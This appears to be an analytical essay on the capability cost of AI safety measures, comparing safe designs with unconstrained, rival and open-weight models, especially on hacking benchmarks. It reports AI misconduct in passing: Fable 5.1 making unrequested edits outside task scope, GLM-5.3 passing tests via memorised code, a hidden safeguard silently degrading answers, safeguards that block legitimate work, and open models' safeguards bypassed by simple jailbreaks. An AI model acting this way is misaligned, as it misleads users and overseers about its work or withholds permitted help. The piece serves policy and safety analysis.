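In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The training restored the models' safety but made them worse at reasoning. Training examples that simply refused made the models safer than examples containing a chain of reasoning did, but also did more damage to their reasoning.

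*STAR-1*, by Zijun Wang and colleagues, offers contrary evidence. Training reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples improved their safety by an average of 40% across four tests and reduced their reasoning ability by an average of only 1.1% across five tasks.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A small set of examples that teach a model to think about whether a request is harmful probably disturbs its reasoning less than a large set of flat refusals. Together, the results suggest that the tax depends on the method of safety training, so someone who tried only one method could badly overestimate or underestimate it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers give further reason for optimism, since their methods had to leave general ability intact to count as successful.

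Both studies added safety to a finished model, whereas large developers can adjust the whole training process. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The studies measured refusals of harmful requests, which is only one part of safety. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb could still deceive its developers when deception helps it finish a task.

### Can safety make a system more useful?

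If a safety measure makes a system better, the tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that such measures exist and that finding more of them is a good strategy, because even developers who don't care about safety would have to use them to keep up. Its main example is training on human feedback. Every leading developer adopted the method, and GPT-4 is much more useful and much better behaved than it was before that training.

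Staying within the limits of a task may be another example, since doing only what was asked matters for safety and also makes a model a better programmer. On FrontierCode, a test of programming skill, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got better at the actual task when it had more time to think, but its overall score fell because it started making small changes nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes. The test counts any change outside the scope of the task as a failure, and customers often do too.

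One commenter on the post objected that the example of human feedback compares the wrong things. People who rate answers usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter thought that if developers told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would be at least as capable and probably more so. Suppose a base model scores 40 for usefulness, 82 after training for helpfulness alone, and 80 after training for both. Human feedback then has a tax of −40 compared with the base model, but the safety part has a tax of +2 compared with the model trained only for helpfulness.

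I think the commenter is right about the causal question, since a developer who didn't care about safety would still do the helpfulness training rather than sell the base model. The reply was that some techniques inherently improve safety and capability together. Such techniques would have a negative tax, but showing that a technique is one of them requires the comparison with the helpfulness-only model.

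Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment could be spent on something else. If a developer spends $10 million on an alignment method that raises a model's score by 4 points, but better data would have raised it by 6 for the same money, the score is 2 points lower than it could have been. Counting that difference is the same requirement as keeping computing power and staff fixed.

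A third objection is that a negative tax doesn't necessarily help safe developers compete with unsafe ones. If a technique adds 5 points for everyone and careless developers use it too, the safe ones are no closer to catching up. They gain only if the careless ones can't get the extra points without also becoming safer. The post accepts that an improvement in capabilities isn't good in itself. Its ideal is a technique that removes the risk of catastrophe and is so useful that nobody can compete without it. That would solve the problem completely, but nobody has found one.

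Other critics thought human feedback doesn't make AI safe in the way that matters most, because it teaches a model to avoid actions people recognise as bad and so may hide failures instead of fixing them. The people defending the post replied that a model that explains how to make anthrax to anyone who asks is also dangerous, and that feedback training reduces this danger. Both sides could be right, in which case the tax on preventing misuse could be negative while the tax on preventing hidden goals remains large or unknown.

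The argument also has a limit, because no training method can remove Carlsmith's second tax, the loss of strategies that require lying to people or threatening them. Negative taxes are most plausible where customers and safety researchers want the same things, such as systems that follow instructions and report failures honestly.

### Who chooses the unconstrained model?

The developer usually decides what to publish as the unconstrained version. For its system cards, Anthropic chooses whether to test Fable or Mythos on each benchmark, depending on the context, and states which one it used. Its summary of results for version 5.1 gives separate scores for the two only on Terminal-Bench. Readers therefore can't work out how much the safeguards lower scores on most tests, and people outside the approved organisations can't run Mythos to check.

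Mythos isn't fully unconstrained either. Anthropic describes it in one part of the card as having more permissive safeguards than Fable and in another as having none. Mythos has also been through the training that shapes Claude's character and teaches it to refuse some requests. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards in some of its tests. A comparison with that version would include more of the performance lost to safety measures, although a careful company's research budget paid for that version too.

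Anthropic may have had an even stronger model than Mythos 5.2. METR tested an early version that, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was better at AI research than the released one. Anthropic's policy requires more precautions for a model that doubles the speed of AI progress, and thezvi finds it plausible that the company deliberately weakened the model to stay below that threshold. This is speculation, and ordinary changes late in training could have had the same effect. Either way, the choice of baseline affects the result, because Fable 5.2 is weaker than Mythos 5.2 at AI research only where its classifiers block it, while both are weaker than the early version.

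Outsiders may not be able to see how much some safety measures reduce a model's performance. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against helping to develop rival frontier models. It would make Fable's answers to such requests less effective, for instance by changing the user's prompt, instead of handing the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, and users now see when Opus 4.8 takes over. Under the original safeguard, anyone who tested Fable on this work would have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened model.

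This safeguard also shows that making a model less useful to its users needn't hurt the developer in every kind of competition. It may lose Anthropic some customers. But if Anthropic's own researchers use the model without the safeguard, it slows the work of rivals who would have used Fable without slowing theirs.

A company selling a safe model wants customers to think the safeguards have no drawbacks. A company asking the government to impose safety requirements on its competitors benefits from saying that the drawbacks are large. Neither has to lie, because each can choose a baseline that makes the drawbacks look small or large.

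### What if nobody would sell the unconstrained version?

A technically accurate baseline can still be commercially irrelevant. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026 and said it hoped to offer this level of ability to all users once it had strong enough safeguards. If it meant that, the alternative to a restricted Fable was that the general public would keep using the Opus models, not that everyone would get an unrestricted Mythos.

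Measured this way, the safeguards made Anthropic more competitive. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points less than Mythos 5.1 but 3.5 points more than Opus 5, the next-best model that ordinary customers could buy. The safeguards account for the first gap, but they also made it possible to sell Fable 5.1 to those customers. Given the test's margin of error, its lead over Opus 5 could be anywhere from nothing to about 8 points.

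The right baseline depends partly on the developer, since a less careful company might have sold the unrestricted model to everybody. It also depends on the law and on customers. If a bank won't buy a model that might leak its data, or a regulator won't allow the model, nobody is under much pressure to abandon safety to match its theoretical performance.

This argument works only for products. In a race to automate AI research, the developer doesn't need to sell the unconstrained model, so that model becomes the right baseline again.

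### A small cost and a large gap

Even a perfect measurement of the safety cost doesn't show whether the safe system can compete. A system's lead over a rival is

lead = (own unconstrained system − rival) − cost of safety.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, a lead of 23.6 points. Safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about 5.1 points, which still leaves it 18.5 points ahead of Sol. The two companies' models ran in different software, so the gaps between them are approximate. Even if Sol had lost no performance to safety, which would be a perfect result when compared with OpenAI's own unconstrained model, it would still be far behind Fable.

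The size of the gap between a company and its rivals also affects how tempting it is to drop a safety measure. Suppose a measure lowers a model's score by 2 points. A company that would lead by 1 point without the measure trails by 1 point with it, so dropping it would put the company in first place. A company that would lead by 10 points still leads by 8 with the measure. A company that would trail by 10 points trails by 12 with it, and dropping it might win back a few customers but wouldn't bring the company close to first place. So a safety measure is most at risk of being dropped when it lowers the score by slightly more than the developer's lead.

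## Should the comparison be with open-weight models that anyone can download?

A customer who dislikes a safe design can switch to another company's product, but that company might raise the price, add safeguards or stop selling it. An open-weight model is a more permanent alternative, because once people have downloaded copies, nobody can take them all back.

Comparing a safe design with open-weight models helps answer two questions. One is whether customers would leave the safe design for a model they can run themselves. The other is how much misuse a safeguard prevents if a criminal can download a model that does the same thing without the safeguard. The answers can differ, since a company that refuses to help anyone break into computers might keep nearly all its customers and still prevent very little hacking.

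### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026, but this figure depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model can therefore count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. If it has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

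*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures based on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind.

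The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, so it is smallest at release. Suppose a new open model came out every 90 days, each matching the best closed model from 64 days earlier. The lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109, which is close to Epoch's four months, also a daily average.

Government testers have paid particular attention to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models on a suite of benchmarks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind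 on cyber*, from Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on an index of hacking ability.

| Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
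| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag it measures has since narrowed. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag also varies by task outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

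The real gap may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the frontier models' most impressive improvements. It also argues that closed models are getting harder to copy. Developers could once train a model on a closed model's complete answers, but for coding agents the most important ingredients are the practice environments, which are easier to hide. AISI may slightly overstate the gap in its tests, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

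### Would customers leave for a model they can run themselves?

Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models and handles just under 1% of the market for running them. According to MIT Sloan, open models achieve about 90% of closed models' performance when they come out, quickly close the gap, and cost 87% less to run. Even so, open models processed only 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter, while nearly 80% went to closed models, mainly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

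So being almost as good for much less money was not enough to win most customers. One possible reason is that the price of running a model is often small compared with the value of the work. Suppose a closed model gets 80% of tasks right at $1 per task, and an open model gets 72% right at 13 cents. If a correct result is worth *V* dollars, the average gains per task are

closed: 0.80*V* − 1
open: 0.72*V* − 0.13

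The closed model is the better buy when a correct result is worth more than about $11. When a correct result is worth $5, the open model is better, with an average gain of $3.47 compared with $3.00 for the closed model.

A safety measure that makes the closed model worse uses up some of this margin. The closed model's success rate can fall from 80% to about 73% before the open model becomes the better buy if a correct result is worth $100, but only to about 76% if it is worth $20. Open models therefore put less pressure on safe designs when the work is more valuable.

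The 20% share is probably out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated blog post, gives open models 69.1% of the tokens in what seems to be a later snapshot of OpenRouter. But if open models still cost 87% less, 69.1% of the tokens would account for only about 23% of the spending, and 20% of the tokens for about 3%. OpenRouter's users can also switch models quickly, so they probably respond to prices faster than a company with one vendor and a long contract.

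Open models also seem to have become good enough for more kinds of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, a difference too small to explain much of that change. More likely, all models have improved so much that one a few months behind can now do jobs that no model could do before. Customers who need only those jobs done have little reason to pay for a better model, even if the lag stays the same.

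This could happen in some industries before others. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Interconnects expects a few frontier companies to sell premium systems that are hard to replicate, while open models spread across the rest of the economy.

Some customers have reasons to switch to open models that don't depend on price or scores. AISI points out that people can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. A customer who objects to Anthropic's data retention, or whose legitimate work triggers a safeguard, might accept a weaker model to avoid the problem.

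An unhappy customer can usually switch to another closed model that is better than any open one, so the strongest rival limits what one careful company can give up. Open models matter most when all the closed companies hold back together. If they stopped releasing stronger models after November's Claude Fable 5.2, an open model would match it between January and May 2027 at the lags Raschka lists. It would probably take somewhat longer, because open developers learn from closed releases and would have no newer ones to learn from. Customers could then get the same quality without the closed companies' safeguards. A coordinated pause in releases that doesn't bind open developers can therefore hold back publicly available AI for only a few months.

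### What does a safeguard prevent?

For misuse, the usual comparison is *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge open releases by how much they raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard on a closed model.

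Suppose 100 people want to use AI to break into a company's computers, and 20 would succeed with an unrestricted closed model, 10 with the best open model, and 2 without AI. If the closed model's developer adds a perfect safeguard and everyone switches to the open model, the safeguard prevents 10 break-ins, compared with 18 if there were no open model to switch to. If the open model becomes as good as the closed one, the safeguard prevents none.

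But this assumes that everyone switches. If only 60 of the 100 set up the open model, about 13 succeed even when it is as good as the closed one (60 × 20% + 40 × 2% = 12.8), so the safeguard still prevents about seven break-ins. A safeguard can still be useful after open models have caught up, but mostly against people who give up easily.

Something like this happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to trusted defenders in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50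 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so it isn't a neutral tester. But if its result is right, restricting Mythos Preview prevented this kind of attack for about four months, and would prevent much less of it now. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Safeguards on newer closed models still matter, because Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking.

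Open models' safeguards do little to change this. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. In May 2026, other testers posing as low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject. AISI's testers met occasional refusals from V4-Pro and got around them by repeating the request. The Decoder reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking tasks at all. Anyone measuring marginal risk should therefore assume that an attacker has the open model's full abilities.

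### Test scores and real attacks

Those abilities may be smaller in practice than test scores suggest. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In another test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code, and remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

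Memory helps much less with private software the model has never seen. But Irregular found the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily distort the gap between open and closed models. The simulated networks in AISI's tests also have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company.

Other evidence suggests that the danger is real. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users.

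Defenders can use the same models, so an open release may also reduce some risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes.

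### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because determined attackers would do the same (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power. Further training nearly eliminated the model's refusals without making it less capable.

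Wallace and colleagues compared their modified version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, and on outside tests it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It also did worse than o3 in hacking. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss added minimal biology risk over existing open models.

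OpenAI hadn't given the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs. The comparison with o3 is less cautious. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get by tricking the product. But OpenAI can monitor o3's users, ban them and withdraw the model, and it can't do any of this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss. A downloadable model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore add more risk than the scores suggest.

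The tests also provide evidence about leaving dangerous subjects out of training data, one of the simplest safe designs. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had cut several sets of biology data by about half. Yet after similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. So the cuts seem to have reduced performance very little and prevented very little misuse. Removing more of the data might have had a greater effect.

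OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the release decision to two questions. Could attackers train the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking? Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology? OpenAI answered no to both. The first question mostly sets a fixed limit, although OpenAI's definition of "High" also refers to increases in existing risks. The second is about marginal risk.

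The decision is harder when a model is dangerous but equally dangerous ones are already available. Anyone who wants to release an open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 now faces that decision.

### Rules that rely on comparisons

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* finds that many AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk but have no shared baseline for it, and compare their models with their competitors'. It contrasts this with aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can't meet that standard by showing that its plane is only slightly more dangerous than a competitor's.

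The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose 12 of the 100 would-be hackers above would succeed with a new open model. That is 10 more than with no AI, two more than with the best existing open model, and eight fewer than with the unrestricted closed model. A developer could report any of these differences as the model's marginal risk.

OpenAI's clause about careless rivals also relies on a comparison of this kind, but the EU uses comparisons more narrowly. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (2025)* helps AI companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These companies may have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that models that qualify as "similarly safe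 or safer" are exempt. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that a company can skip independent evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code.

This rule compares the new model with a compliant one, whereas most marginal-risk arguments compare it with whatever is available. A company can't point to a careless competitor's model and claim an exemption because its own is no worse. It also has to show that the two models have similar benchmark results and characteristics, such as architecture. Companies typically have that information only about their own models, so the comparator is usually an earlier model from the same company.

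### When the baseline keeps rising

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* warns of a "slippery slope" in which using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. The warning applies most strongly to open models because, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be too dangerous.

Suppose a rule allows a release if the model is at most 5% more dangerous than the best one people can already download, and every developer uses the full allowance. After 10 releases, the newest model is 63% more dangerous than the original baseline, and after 20 it is 165% more dangerous, even though every release followed the rule. A fixed limit of 50% above the original baseline would have stopped the ninth release.

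Each developer's argument can still be correct in isolation. If eight models are already available, blocking the ninth prevents only a 5% increase. But the next developer can use each release as an excuse for its own. A marginal-risk test is therefore easier to defend for a developer whose decision won't influence others than for one whose releases others follow closely.

Marginal risk can also look too small if the baseline includes models that attackers can't use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* proposes the strictest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier. But open models usually trail closed ones by months, so those checks would rarely apply. GLM-5.3 was no better than Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, yet it probably added a lot of risk, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. The baseline for misuse should be what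 attackers can get, which includes a closed model only to the extent that its safeguards fail.

The baseline should also include price. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At those list prices, an attacker with $1,000 can afford 80 tasks with Opus and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek. So an open model can add risk by making existing abilities cheaper, even if it has no new ones.

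According to the same framework, a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm a model will do, partly because other people can train it further. The framework suggests defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. Developers would then know when their original estimate had become wrong, though they still couldn't recall the model.

A fixed limit avoids the slippery slope only if it binds every developer. If one company obeys it and doesn't make the ninth release, another can make it instead. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework apparently didn't yet cover open models, so a company could avoid the review by releasing an equally capable model openly.

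## How much does the verdict change with the choice of tasks and rival?

Three task sets and three comparators give nine possible verdicts on the same design. Developers rarely publish enough scores to fill in all nine, so this section begins with invented numbers.

### Nine verdicts on one design

Suppose a company sells a model that refuses most requests to break into computers and needs human approval for some steps in AI research. Testers compare it with the strongest rival, with the company's own model without these restrictions, and with the best open-weight model. They scale the scores so that the strongest rival gets 100 on every task.

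| System | Paid everyday work | AI research | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 96 | 92 | 20 |
| Strongest rival | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Own unconstrained model | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Best open-weight model | 88 | 85 | 80 |

The restrictions don't lower the company's score on everyday work, but they lower it by 4 points on AI research and 76 points on cyber attack. Even without them, the company would be 4 points behind its rival.

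The design passes if it scores at least 95% as high as the comparator. The verdict for "all tasks" uses the lowest of the three ratios, while the one for paid work weights everyday work at 0.9, AI research at 0.1 and cyber attack at 0.

| Task set | Strongest rival | Own unconstrained model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (worst ratio) | 20 / 100 = 20%, fails | 20 / 96 = 21%, fails | 20 / 80 = 25%, fails |
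| AI research alone | 92 / 100 = 92%, fails | 92 / 96 = 95.8%, passes | 92 / 85 = 108%, passes |
| Paid work (weighted) | 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 92% = 95.6%, passes | 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 95.8% = 99.6%, passes | 0.9 × 109.1% + 0.1 × 108.2% = 109%, passes |

The design passes in five of the nine comparisons. Depending on the tasks chosen, a critic could correctly report that it loses to every rival, or an advertiser that it keeps up with all of them. The choice of rival changes the verdict only in the middle row.

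That is partly because the design is so lopsided. A second design might score 90 on all three kinds of task if its developer spent a few months on safety before training it. It would get 90% against the rival and 94% against the company's own unconstrained model, so it would fail in both columns whatever the tasks are. Against the open-weight model, its lowest ratio would be 102%, so it would pass in all three rows, and its verdict would depend only on the comparator.

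Disputes about refusals are therefore mostly about which tasks to count, while those about delays mostly concern which rival to compare against. Someone who defends a six-week delay by pointing to the tasks customers pay for probably hasn't addressed the objection.

To pass the top row against the open-weight model, the design would have to score 76 on cyber attack, which would make it almost as useful to a criminal as the free download. But a government that wants the model for a conflict with another state would see a score of 20 as a serious weakness.

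### Moving the pass mark and the weights

The 95% pass mark was arbitrary, and a small change to it matters more than one might expect.

| Pass mark | Verdicts that pass, out of nine |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 96% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

Raising the pass mark from 95% to 96% reverses the verdicts on paid work against the rival and on AI research against the company's own model. But in the top row, the design fails every comparison unless the pass mark is 25% or lower, which is implausibly low.

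Measurement error makes the close verdicts even less certain. If every score had a standard error of 1 point, the 95.6% for paid work against the rival would have a standard error of about 1.25 points. The design is only 0.6 points above the mark, so it could easily fail a second round of testing, and a developer who reports only "passes" hides that risk.

The weights have a similar effect. AI research can make up at most 25% of paid work before the design fails against the rival, because

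0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 92% = 95%.

Programming makes up 30% of Claude's usage but only 4% of American jobs, which gives an idea of how far such weights can differ. The design gets 94.8% and fails if AI research has a weight of 30%, but gets 95.8% and passes if the weight is 4%.

Cyber attack had no weight in the paid-work row. The table shows how much weight it can have before the design fails, if the other two kinds of task keep their nine-to-one ratio.

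| Comparator | Largest weight on cyber attack that still passes |
|---|---|
| Strongest rival | 0.8% |
| Own unconstrained model | 5.8% |
| Best open-weight model | 16.7% |

A weight of 0.8% is so small that evidence about what customers buy could not justify choosing it over 0.5% or 1.5%. The design keeps up with its strongest rival on paid work only if customers pay for practically no work of this kind. The 0.8% limit also assumes that strength on one task makes up for weakness on another point for point. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the limit against the rival falls to 0.4%.

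### GPT-6 Astra, in two versions

Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September 2026, resembles the invented design in its hacking ability. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

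OpenAI released the model with different limits for different users. The public version reviews code for security flaws and repairs them, but refuses more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak, its programme for security work.

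"Astra" refers to at least two systems, which affects how to read the scores reported for Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state-of-the-art in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the announcement reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

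OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards in the public product. According to a footnote, the ExploitGym score it gives for Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. This is a fair comparison of two systems that most customers can't use, but it doesn't show how the public Astra compares with the public Fable on the same work.

It can be unclear which version of a model counts as unconstrained. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two kinds of access. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specially for hacking, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built from GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version would look further behind in a comparison with Daybreak Red, because the gap would include skills that OpenAI added as well as those it held back.

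### Which cells have numbers?

The scores for paid work and general ability come from one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, v4.3, in early September. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight models, both scored 44, according to a copy of the announcement in the newsletter The Code. The table divides Astra's score by the comparator's.

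| Tasks | Strongest rival on that test | Astra without safeguards | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 53 / 53 = 100% (Claude Fable 5.1) | No public score | 53 / 44 = 120% (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) |
| Business workflows | 68.5 / 66.7 = 103% (Grok 4.6) | No public score | 68.5 / 62.2 = 110% (GLM-5.3) |
| Difficult terminal tasks | 59.1 / 52.0 = 114% (Claude Fable 5.1) | No public score | Not in the announcement |
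| Writing exploits | No score for public Astra | No score for public Astra | No score for public Astra |

Every cell with a number passes. The business workflows are 657 tasks in areas such as finance, marketing and customer support, so they are a reasonable sample of paid office work. The terminal tasks are the closest in the index to AI research because they include machine learning and science, but they are a poor substitute for it. No part of the index measures whether a model can choose a good research question or notice that an approach has failed.

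The middle column is empty because nobody has published general scores for Astra with its safeguards off. These safeguards can affect more than hacking. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't seem related to security. In ChatGPT, a user can review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens.

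OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for Astra on the terminal test, and Artificial Analysis reports 59.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable because they ran the model in different software. OpenAI's score is lower, even though it might come from a less restricted version. The choice of source has a larger effect on the comparison with Fable 5.1. Astra reaches 104% of Fable's result with the scores in OpenAI's table and 114% with those from Artificial Analysis.

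The bottom row has no figures, but public Astra almost certainly fails the all-tasks test against its own unrestricted version. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards. If 8.5% of the exploit tasks got through and Astra then did as well as its unrestricted version, it would score about 3.6% on ExploitGym, or 8.5% of the unrestricted score. This is a guess, because the ExploitGym tasks don't include attempts to trick the model and OpenAI has other safeguards as well, but the true score would have to be more than ten times higher than this for Astra to pass.

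### Where the index puts hacking

The invented design did well on paid work because cyber attack had a weight of 0, and the Intelligence Index also gives cyber attack almost no weight. The index gives 30% of its weight to agents' work, 20% to coding, 30% to general ability and 20% to scientific reasoning. None of its tests is mainly about hacking, although some of the terminal tasks involve security. Astra's refusals therefore have almost no effect on its score of 53.

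Suppose the index included exploit writing, and public Astra scored 0 on it. Against a rival with no such restriction that equalled Astra on everything else, Astra would fall below 95% once exploit writing had more than 5% of the weight. Against the open-weight models, which start further behind, exploit writing would need about 21% of the weight to have the same effect.

A weight of 0 is probably too low for OpenAI's own business. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales of defensive security as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Defenders often need an exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous, and public Astra won't write one. But they also need code reviews and repairs, which it offers. A fair test of paid work would have to score exploit writing separately from reviews and repairs, because a single "cybersecurity" task would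 hide this difference.

Refusals can also disappear from a table when scores are left blank. OpenAI's announcement includes three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry but shows only dashes for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and a footnote explains that these models refuse most of the questions. Fable loses nothing for these refusals if a reader averages only the tests with scores, but it does very badly on all three if each refusal counts as a failure. On a test of health questions, OpenAI instead let Claude Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused.

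### The same models on a different scale

OpenAI's announcement also gives scores from v4.1.1, an older version of the same index. There Astra scores 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7, so Astra fails with 93% of its rival's score. On v4.3 it passes with 100%. The models are the same, and the two results appeared within days of each other. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, and Astra ranked first on both of the tests it added or upgraded in v4.3.

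This doesn't mean that Artificial Analysis favoured OpenAI. The company says it wanted harder tests and more private ones, which are difficult to prepare for, and both are good reasons. But the two versions lead to different verdicts, so a developer who could choose between them could pick the verdict it preferred.

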